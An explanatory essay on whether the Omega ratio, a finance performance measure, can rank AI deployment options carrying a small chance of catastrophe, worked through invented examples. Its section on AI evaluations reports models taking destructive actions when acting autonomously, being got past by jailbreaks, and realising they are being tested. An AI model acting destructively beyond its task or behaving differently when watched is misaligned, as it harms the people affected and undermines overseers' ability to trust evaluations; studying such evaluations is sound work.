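# Whether the Omega ratio can rank AI deployments that carry a small risk of catastrophe

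## Ranking AI deployments by their possible outcomes

The Omega ratio scores an uncertain prospect with a single number. Con Keating and William Shadwick introduced it in 2002 for comparing investments. The user picks a level of return that separates gains from losses, then divides the expected gain above that level by the expected shortfall below it. The investment with the higher Omega is supposed to be the better bet. In *An Introduction to Omega*, Keating and Shadwick (2002) promised that investors could use it to "rank and evaluate portfolios unequivocally".

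Omega can score any choice with uncertain results, not just investments, provided the results fit on one numerical scale. A company deciding how to release an AI system faces roughly this kind of choice. The AI case is awkward because nearly all the possible outcomes are good or mildly bad, but a very few, very unlikely ones are terrible. It is far from obvious whether a score like Omega handles those few sensibly.

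### Deployment options

A deployment option is one way of releasing or using an AI system, so it includes more than the choice of model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the extra harm a model could do by helping cyberattackers and multiplies it by a factor for the manner of release. The factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface and less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because anyone can download the model and remove its safety features. Under the paper's illustrative figures, the same model could be unacceptable as a public service but tolerable if only its developer uses it.

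In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) move even further from the model. They want to compare whole policies, meaning the rules for when a system looks something up, calls a larger model, passes a request to a person or declines to answer. They imagine an assistant that receives three requests: rewrite a meeting note, find a supplier's current return policy, and decide whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. Someone can fix a mistake on the first with a minute of rewriting, but a mistake on the third may set off an action nobody authorised. A benchmark might still count all three as the same sort of task.

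For ranking, a deployment option is a probability distribution, which lists its possible outcomes and the probability of each. An outcome here is the net gain or loss from a year's deployment, in millions of dollars, compared with not deploying.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) show how one might build the harmful side of such a distribution. They break a risk into scenarios. For each scenario, they ask experts how often someone starts the chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much damage follows if it does. Then they draw many random samples from those estimates and add up the results, which lets them make claims of the form "there is an X% probability of more than $Y of damage a year". The beneficial side needs a separate estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds only limited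 research that offers explicit risk measures or estimates for the most advanced systems.

The three options below are invented. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and the threshold between gain and loss is 0.

| Invented option | Good year | Bad year | Catastrophe | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | +100, probability 0.98 | −10, probability 0.0199 | −100,000, probability 0.0001 | 87.8 |
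| Restricted | +40, probability 0.95 | −10, probability 0.05 | none | 37.5 |
| Hardened | +100, probability 0.98 | −10, probability 0.019999 | −100,000, probability 0.000001 | 97.7 |

One can picture Broad as a release to the general public, Restricted as access for a small group of vetted customers, and Hardened as the public release with safeguards that make the catastrophe a hundred times less likely. (The safeguards cost nothing in this example. Real ones usually would.)

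The mean is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For Broad that is 98 − 0.199 − 10, or about 87.8. By the mean, Hardened comes first, Broad second and Restricted a distant third.

Any sound score should rank Hardened above Broad, because the two are identical except that Hardened moves most of the catastrophe's probability to an ordinary bad year. Broad and Restricted are harder to compare. Broad earns about $50 million a year more than Restricted on average, but each year it has a one in ten thousand chance of losing $100 billion, while Restricted never loses more than $10 million.

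### Pricing the harm

The table rests on the assumption that benefits and harms can be measured on one scale. It does not account for who receives the gains and who suffers the losses, and someone must already have assigned a value to everything that could go wrong.

Choosing a unit is fairly easy for some harms. Murray and colleagues measure cyberattacks in dollars because the damage they are modelling is economic. Anterola and colleagues also use dollars for cyberattacks, but they count casualties for biological weapons, on the grounds that converting deaths into money would add a "contestable conversion parameter". Besides changing the arithmetic, the choice of unit can affect how much risk people will accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 set of recommendations on which AI risks to rule out, warns that risk appetites may differ considerably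 depending on whether harm is measured in lost lives or lost quality of life.

Abbas and colleagues doubt that every harm has a price. A mistaken refund does, but in their view a severe clinical error can only be ranked as more or less severe than other errors, and adding its severity score to an amount of money would give a number with no meaningful unit. They leave such harms out of the total and cap their probability instead.

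The price assigned to a catastrophe matters a great deal in the invented example. Suppose the $100 billion stands for ten thousand deaths at $10 million each. At a little over $60 million each, the same event would cost more than $603 billion, and that change alone would put Broad's mean below Restricted's. Hardened is much less sensitive, since its catastrophe would have to cost about $60 trillion before its mean fell that far. The ranking of Broad against Restricted therefore depends much more on the price than the ranking of Hardened against either does.

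### The threshold and the tail

The cumulative distribution function, F(x), describes a whole distribution by giving the probability that the outcome is x or lower, for every x. For Broad, F is 0 below −100,000, 0.0001 from −100,000 up to −10, 0.02 from −10 up to +100, and 1 from +100 onwards. For Restricted, F is 0 below −10, 0.05 from −10 up to +40, and 1 from +40 onwards.

Hardened and Broad have the same curve from −10 upwards. They differ only between −100,000 and −10, where one curve has a height of 0.0001 and the other 0.000001. Both would look like zero on an ordinary chart, but the interval is very long, and a score may or may not depend on its length.

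The threshold, τ, is the point on the horizontal axis that separates losses from gains. In finance, people often call it the minimum acceptable return. In *A Universal Performance Measure*, Keating and Shadwick (2002) let the user choose τ. They suggest the inflation rate for an investment that pays a pensioner's income, or the return on a benchmark index for a fund that aims for growth. If τ is 0 for the three deployment options, a gain is any outcome better than not deploying.

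The catastrophic tail is the far left of the curve, where outcomes are both very bad and very unlikely. It has no natural starting point, but American legislation provides one possible threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The worst outcome of Broad and Hardened is a hundred times that dollar figure.

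Saying that a tail like this "carries little weight" can mean that its probability is small, which is true of Broad by construction, whatever the formula. It can also mean that the tail has little influence on the final score, and whether that is true depends entirely on the formula.

Of every 200 Broad outcomes below zero, on average 199 are the ordinary loss of $10 million and one is the catastrophe. The catastrophe therefore barely affects a score that only counts bad outcomes. But it lowers the mean by 10, about fifty times as much as the 0.199 from all the ordinary losses together. Both calculations use the same probabilities, but the mean also accounts for the size of each loss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 paper on safety testing, makes this point about tests that record how often a model misbehaves: a frequent, minor harm may matter less than a rare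 and catastrophic one.

### The trouble with the Sharpe ratio

When Omega appeared, investors already widely used the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966. It is an investment's average return minus the return on a risk-free asset such as a Treasury bill, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns scatter around their average. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, calls it the industry standard. Lux (2002), in *Risk Gets Riskier*, reported that Sharpe was among those who worried about the ratio.

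The main problem is the denominator, the standard deviation. It depends on the squared distance of each return from the average, so a return far above the average raises it as much as one equally far below. The ratio therefore counts large gains as risk, as well as large losses. Kidd concludes that the ratio suits investments whose expected returns follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, but not those with lopsided returns.

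Keating and Shadwick used two imaginary assets to show what the Sharpe ratio leaves out. Both have a mean return of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so their Sharpe ratios are identical, but one distribution is the mirror image of the other. A return four standard deviations below the mean is five times as likely with the first asset as with the second.

The three deployment options show the same defect more clearly. Not deploying can serve as the risk-free asset, so there is no risk-free return to subtract. Restricted then has a Sharpe ratio of 3.44, Hardened 0.96 and Broad 0.09. If Broad's catastrophe were instead a windfall of the same size, bringing in $100 billion in one year in ten thousand, its score would rise only to 0.11. This version of Broad would never lose more than $10 million, would have a bad year less often than Restricted, and would earn more in every good year. Restricted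 is plainly the worse of the two, yet its score is about thirty times higher. The small change in Broad's score suggests that the catastrophe being bad had very little to do with why the original score was low.

This also happens with less extreme numbers. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) took American share prices from 1981 to 1999 and imagined analysts who always know which half of the firms in their industry will do better over the coming year. The analysts buy those firms' shares and bet against the rest, so they make money every year. Spread equally across industries, the strategy has a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because its gains vary in size from year to year and the ratio penalizes that variation.

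Goetzmann and colleagues then looked for the strategy that would maximize the Sharpe ratio without any skill. In that strategy, an investor sells off the chance of very large gains and sells other investors insurance against a crash. The premiums bring in a steady, modest profit, with occasional disastrous losses. The researchers mention Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Part of its method was apparently to sell protection against steep falls in American share prices, and the Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

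Broad has much the same shape. Over a run of years without the catastrophe, its Sharpe ratio would be about 6.4, compared with 3.4 for Restricted. With the catastrophe included, it is 0.09. The ratio can therefore make a dangerous option look good when the record is short. Including the catastrophe lowers the ratio, but a harmless windfall lowers it almost as much.

Keating and Shadwick proposed Omega because they wanted a measure that separates gains from losses and uses the whole distribution rather than only its mean and standard deviation. Their argument is a good criticism of the Sharpe ratio.

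Many users, however, know Omega as a simpler ratio, the probability of an outcome above the threshold divided by the probability of one below it. The *omega_ratio* page in the documentation for QF-Lib, a financial software library, describes it that way, and FE Analytics' *Omega* help page for fund investors comes close to doing so. The founding paper may have encouraged the mistake. Before defining Omega, Keating and Shadwick compare two assets by their "likelihood of gain to loss", 0.338 for one and 0.254 for the other, and those figures are simple ratios of probabilities.

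## Counting the outcomes above and below a threshold

For an outcome X, the simpler measure, or probability ratio, is P(X > τ) / P(X < τ), where P stands for probability.

With the threshold at 0, Broad has a 0.98 probability of a gain and a 0.02 probability of a loss, so its ratio is 49. Restricted's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so its ratio is 19. Hardened's ratio is also 49, because the probabilities of its two kinds of loss add up to 0.02.

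Broad and Hardened tie, even though the catastrophe is a hundred times more likely under Broad, because the ratio depends only on which side of the threshold outcomes fall on. Broad's ratio would be 49 whether its catastrophe cost $10 million, like its other losses, or a trillion dollars.

If no outcome falls exactly on the threshold, the probabilities of a gain and a loss add up to 1. If p is the probability of a loss, the ratio is (1 − p)/p, or 1/p − 1, which falls as p rises. Ranking options from the highest ratio to the lowest therefore gives the same order as ranking them from the lowest p to the highest. The ratio changes only the spacing between options. For instance, cutting p from 2% to 1% raises the ratio from 49 to 99.

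Outcomes exactly on the threshold break this equivalence. They can plausibly occur with AI, since an assistant that declines a request may leave everyone where they would have been without it. Suppose one option gains with probability 0.5, breaks even with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.1, giving a ratio of 5. Another gains with probability 0.84, breaks even with probability 0.02 and loses with probability 0.14, giving a ratio of 6. The second option ranks higher despite losing more often. This problem does not affect the three invented options, because none of them ever breaks even.

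### Why people confuse it with Omega

In the founding paper, Keating and Shadwick compare two assets, A and B, whose returns follow bell curves with the same mean, 7, but B's curve is wider. An investor who regards any return below 8 as a loss has about a 25% chance of a gain with B and 20% with A. Dividing the chance of a gain by the chance of a loss gives 0.338 for B and 0.254 for A, so this ratio favours B. At a threshold of 6 it favours A, by 3.94 to 2.96. Keating and Shadwick then say that the assets' ranking by Omega also reverses when the threshold crosses the mean.

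*An Introduction to Omega* repeats the exercise with another pair of assets. Their ratios are 0.77 and 0.59 at one threshold. At another, the ratios are 1.71 and 1.31, and the assets' ranking is reversed. Keating and Shadwick then turn to Omega, which they liken to "this simple process".

Neither paper equates the two measures. Keating and Shadwick introduce the formal definition of Omega by comparing an investment to a bet, where one first asks how much one could win or lose. Under that definition, Omega at a threshold of 8 is about 0.18 for B and 0.12 for A, well below 0.338 and 0.254.

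But both measures rank the curves in the same order, as they always will for two bell curves that share a mean. Both favour the narrower curve when the threshold is below the mean and the wider one when it is above. A reader of these examples therefore has no reason to suspect that there are two measures. Keating and Shadwick's phrase for Omega, "probability weighted ratio of gains to losses", probably adds to the confusion, because it is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities.

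### Roy's safety-first rule

Long before Omega, the British economist A. D. Roy proposed choosing the option least likely to fall below some level, which he called the disaster level. His paper, "Safety First and the Holding of Assets", appeared in Econometrica in 1952. When no outcome falls exactly on the disaster level, ranking by the probability ratio is equivalent to Roy's rule.

*Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes Roy's full rule as minimizing the probability of disaster while keeping expected final wealth at or above the disaster level. With that level at 0, the added condition on expected wealth excludes none of the three options, because all have positive means. Broad would fail it only if its catastrophe cost more than about $978 billion.

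The main alternative to the safety-first rule was to give every outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and maximize the average. Roy disliked this approach. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) quotes his remark that a man who wants advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility". One can still write the safety-first rule as a crude utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome above the disaster level and 0 to every outcome below it.

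Calculating the probability of disaster requires the whole distribution, which investors rarely know. Roy instead used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. If the mean is k standard deviations above the disaster level, the probability of landing at or below that level is at most 1/k². An investor minimizes this limit by maximizing k, which is the mean minus the disaster level, divided by the standard deviation. If the disaster level is the risk-free return, k is the Sharpe ratio. Pav points out that Roy described this ratio 14 years before Sharpe did.

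For returns that follow a bell curve, maximizing k and minimizing the probability of disaster give the same rankings. Pav finds little difference for ordinary investments. In one example, the Sharpe ratio is 0.07 per day and returns are skewed towards losses. Pav converts the probability of disaster to the same scale and gets about 0.072 over 60 days and 0.070 over 252 days.

For the three deployment options, though, the difference is enormous:

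| Option | Probability of a loss | Probability ratio | k (Sharpe ratio) | Chebyshev's limit on the probability of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2% | 49 | 0.09 | above 100% |
| Restricted | 5% | 19 | 3.44 | 8.4% |
| Hardened | 2% | 49 | 0.96 | above 100% |

The inequality is useless for Broad and Hardened because a limit above 100% rules nothing out. Roy's shortcut ranks Restricted first, but the exact probability, which is what Roy cared about, ranks Broad and Hardened as tied for first. The shortcut is sensitive to the size of the catastrophe because a huge loss increases the standard deviation. The exact calculation is closer to Roy's aim, but it doesn't account for how large the catastrophe is.

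Counting does have one clear advantage over the Sharpe ratio, because making an outcome better can never make the score worse. In one of Pav's examples, adding a one in ten thousand chance of a 25% bonus lowers an investment's Sharpe ratio from 0.1 to 0.0995, but it cannot raise the probability of a loss.

More generally, one option has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it is no more likely than the other to land at or below any given level. Pav shows that Roy's rule never ranks the dominant option lower. But the rule can rank the two equally, as it does with Hardened and Broad when the threshold is 0, even though Hardened dominates Broad.

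Pav does not recommend the rule to investors. Because it sorts all returns into two classes, it does nothing to control severe tail losses, and it may fail to encourage diversification. Pav can imagine people following it anyway, such as a fund manager who wants to beat a benchmark over the next month because clients might otherwise withdraw their money. If clients leave after any shortfall, the manager has little reason to care about its size, even though the clients lose more money when it is larger.

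### Failure rates in AI evaluations

Developers of AI systems often report counts of this kind. Testers give a model requests or tasks, mark each result pass or fail, and publish the percentage. In one set of tests, requests for help with cyberattacks use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of these requests and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These percentages give probability ratios of about 10.8 and 1.4.

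That is a large improvement, but the percentage gives no information about the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse. A reply that explained a well-known trick and one that supplied a working attack on a hospital would each count as one failure. (Refusals are also only one of several layers of protection, so the figure is not the probability that an attacker succeeds.)

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, contain many such figures. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to the April 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84% on single requests that violated the company's rules, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, 10,000 such requests would produce 216 harmful replies. The rate would be the same whether all 216 explained how to grow cannabis or one of them instead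 gave usable help with a biological weapon.

The mix of failures changes from model to model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's harmless-response rate on single requests was slightly lower than its predecessor's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Deciding whether this is an overall improvement requires judging how bad each kind of failure is, which a count of failures does not measure.

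The same problem affects tests of models acting on their own. *Overview*, another page of the Mythos Preview summary, reports that destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations. The probability ratio therefore rose from 3 to 124. But the summary also describes the card's argument that the rare misaligned actions of a more capable model have more severe consequences. Expected harm over the same number of tasks would have risen if the average destructive action had become more than about 31 times as harmful.

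Testers sometimes grade results on a scale but report only the share at or above a threshold. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) describes how Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2 realised that it was being tested. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic published the share that scored 6 or higher, which was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The scale runs from no sign of awareness to awareness that shapes what the model does, so it does not measure harm. But the published share loses information in the same way as a count of harmful outcomes, because it treats a 6 the same as a 10 and a 5 the same as a 1.

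Developers do discuss severity, but mostly in words and apart from the overall failure rates, so anyone who compares models by those rates alone will miss it. Anthropic says in the Opus 5.5 card that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". OpenAI says that Astra's improvements extend to high-severity scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

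A test with no failures is also a problem, because the probability ratio then has a zero in its denominator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

### When counting is enough

The main advantage of counting is that a tester only has to decide whether a reply broke a rule. Nobody has to assign a value to a death or put a clinical error and a mistaken refund on the same scale. Broad's mean depends heavily on the value assigned to its catastrophe, but its probability ratio is 49 whatever that value is. People who disagree about the value can still agree on the count, which is useful for comparing successive versions of a model on the same test.

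Ranking options by the number of failures is only partly neutral, because it treats all failures as equally bad. That is itself a judgement about their size, usually an unstated one.

The judgement is right when, under every option, each success brings a gain of G and each failure a loss of L. If p is the probability of failure, the mean is (1 − p)G − pL, or G − p(G + L), so the option with the fewest failures also has the highest mean. Counting mistakes is probably a good way to compare assistants that only rewrite meeting notes, where each mistake wastes about a minute of someone's time.

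Counting also makes sense when success is all or nothing. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) considers investors who plan to withdraw money from a portfolio on a fixed schedule and want the best chance of completing it. It uses Roy's rule with a disaster level of 0 rather than a more elaborate model from Levy and Levy (2009), which maximizes a weighted average of utility and the probability of avoiding disaster. That seems reasonable if completing the schedule is the only goal. For the deployment options, the weighted average would be an improvement, at least if the mean served as the utility. Broad and Hardened have the same probability of avoiding a loss, so the mean would break the tie in Hardened's favour.

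The invented options do not meet the condition of equal losses, since the catastrophe is ten thousand times as large as an ordinary bad year. Someone who took Roy's word "disaster" literally might set the threshold at a loss of $1 billion instead of 0. The probability of falling below it would be one in ten thousand for Broad, one in a million for Hardened and zero for Restricted, so the count would then separate Hardened from Broad. But a loss of $2 billion would still count the same as a loss of $100 billion.

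## How the Omega ratio weighs the size of gains and losses

In the Omega ratio, a loss of $100 billion weighs fifty times as much as an equally likely loss of $2 billion. To calculate it, one measures how far each outcome lands from the threshold, multiplies that distance by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results separately for gains and losses. Omega is the total for gains divided by the total for losses:

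Ω(τ) = E[max(X − τ, 0)] / E[max(τ − X, 0)]

Here E stands for the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability, and max(X − τ, 0) is the amount by which X exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The numerator is the expected gain above the threshold, and the denominator is the expected shortfall below it. (In finance, "expected shortfall" usually means the average loss within a stated worst fraction of cases. Here the average covers every case, and outcomes above the threshold count as zero.)

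With the threshold at 0, Broad's expected gain is 0.98 × 100, or 98. Its expected shortfall is 10.199, of which 0.199 comes from ordinary bad years and 10 from the catastrophe. Its Omega is therefore 98/10.199, or about 9.6.

| Option | Expected gain | Expected shortfall | Omega | Probability ratio | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 98 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 49 | 87.8 |
| Restricted | 38 | 0.5 | 76 | 19 | 37.5 |
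| Hardened | 98 | 0.3 | 327 | 49 | 97.7 |

Omega distinguishes Hardened from Broad, which the probability ratio could not do. It also ranks Restricted far above Broad, whereas the probability ratio and the mean both rank Broad above Restricted.

### Two areas on a chart

Keating and Shadwick define Omega by two areas on the chart of the cumulative distribution function F. If a is the lowest possible outcome and b the highest, their formula is

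Ω(τ) = ∫ (1 − F(x)) dx from τ to b, divided by ∫ F(x) dx from a to τ

The denominator is the area under the curve to the left of the threshold. The numerator is the area to the right of the threshold, between the curve and a horizontal line at height 1.

The strip under Broad's curve from −100,000 to −10 is 0.0001 high and 99,990 long, so its area is 9.999. The strip from −10 to 0 is 0.02 high, so its area is 0.2. The two areas add up to 10.199, which equals the expected shortfall. To the right of 0, the curve stays at 0.02 until it reaches 100, so the region above it is 0.98 high and has an area of 98. Hardened's long strip is one-hundredth as high as Broad's, so its area is about 0.1.

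The areas match the expected gain and shortfall because F accumulates probability. An outcome 30 below the threshold with probability p raises the curve by p from that point onwards. This adds a strip 30 wide and p high. Its area is 30p, the same amount the outcome adds to the expected shortfall.

In *Downside Risk analysis applied to the Hedge Funds universe*, Perelló uses integration by parts to prove the same for smooth distributions. The proof requires the probability density to fall faster than 1/x² far out in both tails. Suppose instead that losses ten times as large are still a tenth as likely. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion then add as much to the expected shortfall as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and so does each further tenfold range. The total grows without limit, and Omega has no useful value. Real harms presumably have some maximum, but with a tail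 like this the score would depend on the maximum an analyst chose.

### Odds times sizes

In their comparison with a bet, Keating and Shadwick start from a ratio simpler than Omega. They multiply the average gain among returns above the threshold by the probability of such a return, do the same for losses, and divide the first figure by the second. They call the result "an estimate of the quality of a bet" because it considers only one size of gain and one size of loss. They then refine it by splitting the returns into smaller and smaller steps.

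In fact the refinement changes nothing, because the simple version already equals Omega. The average gain among gains, multiplied by the probability of a gain, is the expected gain. Caporin, Costola and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Ab)Use of Omega?*, write Omega in this form, which rearranges to:

Ω = probability ratio × (average gain when there is a gain / average loss when there is a loss)

Broad loses $510 million in an average losing year, because one losing year in 200 is the catastrophe. Its Omega is 49 × 100/510, or 9.6. Hardened loses only $15 million in an average losing year, so its Omega is 49 × 100/15, or 327. Restricted's Omega is 19 × 40/10, or 76.

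The Omega ratio is the ratio of the probability of a gain to the probability of a loss, multiplied by the ratio of the average gain to the average loss. It is often misread as the ratio of probabilities alone, which gives the right value only when the average gain and the average loss are the same size.

### Why Omega and the mean disagree

Each outcome lies above the threshold by some gain or below it by some shortfall. Averaged over all outcomes, the expected gain minus the expected shortfall must therefore equal the mean minus the threshold. Klar and Müller (2018), in *On Consistency of the Omega Ratio with Stochastic Dominance Rules*, use this to rewrite Omega as

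Ω(τ) = 1 + (mean − τ) / expected shortfall

If the threshold equals the mean, the fraction is zero and Omega is 1, whatever the distribution looks like. With the threshold at 87.8, for instance, Broad's expected gain and expected shortfall cancel out. An option with an Omega above 1 has a mean above the threshold. (Shadwick (2010), in *The Geometry of Probability Distributions*, turns the ratio upside down, dividing losses by gains, so there a smaller Omega is better.)

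With the threshold at 0, the fraction is the mean divided by the expected shortfall. Broad's mean is 2.3 times Restricted's, but its expected shortfall is 20 times as large, so Restricted has the higher Omega.

The comparison also depends on the assumed cost of the catastrophe. Broad's Omega would equal Restricted's at a cost of about $10.9 billion, while its mean would equal Restricted's at about $603 billion. Between those two costs, Restricted has the higher Omega and Broad has the higher mean. An analyst who estimates the cost at $100 billion therefore can't resolve the disagreement by making the estimate a little more precise, because the two measures would still disagree if the true cost were five times higher or lower.

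### A call price over a put price

The two halves of the ratio correspond to the payoffs of a call option and a put option. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike. It pays the amount by which the asset ends up above the strike, or nothing if it ends up below. A put option is the right to sell at the strike, and it pays the amount by which the asset ends up below the strike.

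Kazemi, Schneeweis and Gupta (2003), in *Omega as a Performance Measure*, prove that Omega is essentially a call price divided by a put price. If both options have strike τ, the call's average payment is the expected gain and the put's is the expected shortfall. Discounting both payments to present value does not change the ratio, because the discount factor cancels. They conclude that Omega is not a "significantly new" measure of risk, since investors had long used options both to capture returns and to limit losses.

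For a deployment, the put is insurance against every loss. An insurer would pay out an average of $10.2 million a year to cover Broad, $500,000 to cover Restricted and $300,000 to cover Hardened. Kazemi and colleagues suggest dividing the mean minus the threshold by the price of this insurance. They call the result Sharpe-Omega because it looks like the Sharpe ratio with a different measure of risk. Discounting aside, Sharpe-Omega equals Omega minus 1, so it always gives the same ranking as Omega.

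The prices in Omega differ from market prices, however. Kazemi and colleagues calculate them from the true probabilities, whereas the standard pricing formulas assume that the asset earns only the riskless rate. In their examples, where the asset earns more than that, the put in Omega is generally cheaper than the put on the market. Insurers also charge more than the average claim, and they would probably charge much more for a policy that might cost them $100 billion in one year. Omega's denominator therefore understates what it would cost Broad's developer to pass the catastrophe on to someone else.

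### The gain-loss ratio

In *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing*, Bernardo and Ledoit (2000) divided an investment's expected gains by its expected losses and called the result the gain-loss ratio. In its simplest form, this is Omega with the threshold at zero, as *Omega and Sharpe ratio* (2019) points out. Keating and Shadwick cite Bernardo and Ledoit and describe Omega as "in the spirit of" the gain-loss literature, but they don't mention that the two ratios coincide, which Perelló later showed. Keating and Shadwick added a variable threshold and studied the resulting curve. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *From Omega to Alpha*, their paper appeared in the Journal of Performance Measurement in 2002, and a fuller mathematical treatment with Ana Cascon followed in 2003.

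Bernardo and Ledoit intended the ratio for pricing assets, not ranking them. In their example, a share pays 2, 1 or 0 with equal probability, a bond always pays 1, and each costs 1 today. They ask what someone should pay for a call option on the share with a strike of 1. The option pays 1 if the share pays 2 and nothing otherwise, so an investor who cares only about the average payoff would pay 1/3.

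A more cautious approach rules out only prices that would let someone make money with no risk of loss. That leaves every price between 0 and 1/2, which is too wide a range to be very useful. Bernardo and Ledoit add the assumption that no combination of the three assets has a gain-loss ratio above some limit, because investors would quickly buy anything that attractive. With a limit of 2, the price must lie between 1/4 and 2/5.

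A riskless profit has an infinite gain-loss ratio because its expected loss is zero. This is useful in pricing, where an infinite ratio indicates a deal that should not exist, but it gives odd results in a ranking. A deployment certain to earn $1,000 a year would score above Hardened and tie with one certain to earn $1 billion. Not deploying has no defined Omega at a threshold of 0, because its expected gain and expected shortfall are both zero.

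Bernardo and Ledoit's general definition also multiplies the probability of each future state by the value of an extra dollar to a benchmark investor in that state, whereas Omega uses the plain probabilities. A dollar is worth more when the investor is poor, so under their definition a loss in bad times counts for more than an equal loss in good times.

### Omega as a pass mark

Suppose a company will deploy a system only if its Omega is at least k. Multiplying both sides by the expected shortfall turns the rule into

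expected gain − k × expected shortfall ≥ 0

Under this rule, each dollar of expected loss cancels k dollars of expected gain. If k is 1, an option passes whenever its mean is at or above the threshold. If k is 10, Broad fails because 98 − 102 is about −4, while Restricted passes by 33 and Hardened by 95. Bernardo and Ledoit interpret the ratio in the same way. At a ratio of two, their benchmark investor receives twice the gain needed to justify buying more of the asset.

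An option's Omega is therefore the heaviest loss weight at which it still passes. Broad passes at any weight up to 9.6, and Restricted at any weight up to 76. In *Ranking Metrics*, Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2026) treat Omega as one of a large class of scores that arise from a series of increasingly strict tests. They require that a better outcome never lowers the score, and that mixing a risky position with a certain one never scores below the lower-scoring of the two. Many scores meet both conditions, and the paper finds that these scores can order the same data very differently.

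Omega ranks options by the highest loss weight at which each still breaks even, which can produce a different order from comparing them at a chosen weight. If someone thinks a dollar of loss matters five times as much as a dollar of gain, Broad is worth 98 − 51 = 47 and Restricted is worth 38 − 2.5 = 35.5, so this person should choose Broad. Restricted comes out ahead only at weights above about 6.2. Omega still ranks Restricted first because it breaks even at a higher weight than Broad does, though this person's weight is only five. A company that has settled on a loss weight would do better to apply it directly.

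A minimum Omega can also be expressed as an amount of money. An expectile is the threshold at which an option's Omega equals a chosen k. *Portfolio Optimization with Expectile and Omega Functions* (2019) proves that, for k above 1, a limit on the expectile is equivalent to a limit on Omega. According to *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026), Bellini and Di Bernardino (2017) interpret the expectile as the amount that must be added to a position to raise its gain-loss ratio to the required level.

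Broad would need a guaranteed extra $3.4 million a year to reach an Omega of 10, and about $657 million a year to reach Restricted's 76. Even the larger sum would offset less than 1% of the loss from a $100 billion catastrophe. It would raise the score mainly by making the good years better, because in Omega a large enough gain can make up for any finite expected loss.

### Two options with the same Omega

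Omega weighs losses in proportion to their size. Below the threshold, the hundred-billionth dollar of loss counts as much as the first. Replacing a loss with one that is ten thousand times as large and ten thousand times less likely therefore leaves Omega unchanged.

An altered version of Restricted shows how much this can hide. The good years stay the same. The bad years, which used to cost $10 million, now almost always break even, but one year in a million brings a loss of $500 billion.

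| | Restricted | Altered Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | +40, probability 0.95 | +40, probability 0.95 |
| Ordinary other year | −10, probability 0.05 | 0, probability 0.049999 |
| Catastrophe | none | −500,000, probability 0.000001 |
| Mean | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Probability ratio | 19 | 950,000 |
| Average loss when there is one | 10 | 500,000 |
| Expected shortfall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Omega | 76 | 76 |

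The expected shortfall is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in the original option and 0.000001 × 500,000 = 0.5 in the altered one. Losses in the altered option are 50,000 times rarer and 50,000 times larger, so the changes in Omega's two factors cancel out exactly and Omega stays the same. The mean doesn't change either. The probability ratio does change, but it favors the altered option, even though that option carries the catastrophic loss.

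Most people would want a measure of risk to distinguish between these two tied options, because a company can absorb a $10 million loss every twenty years or so, but no company could pay for $500 billion of damage. Someone who cares only about expected dollars would accept the tie, since the two options are equally good by that standard, and the altered one still has a far smaller expected loss than Broad.

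Caporin and colleagues similarly warn that two investments with nearly the same mean can have the same Omega ratio even when one is obviously riskier, because gains and losses offset each other in the calculation.

Shadwick provides some evidence from real prices, though he presents it as a point in Omega's favour. He took 10,361 days of returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and removed the day of the crash, 19 October 1987. The standard deviation changed by 2.23%, while the expected shortfall below the mean, which is Omega's denominator when the threshold is the mean, changed by only 0.29%. Shadwick considers this stability useful for filtering noise out of measurements. That makes sense if the extreme reading is an instrument error, but the 1987 crash was real, and an investor might well want a measure of risk to reflect it.

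Bernardo and Ledoit's adjusted probabilities could distinguish the two versions of Restricted. If a dollar were worth three times as much in the catastrophe as in any other year, the altered option's ratio would fall to about 25, while the original's would stay at 76. Someone would have to choose the factor of three. Raising losses to a higher power before averaging them would also distinguish the two versions.

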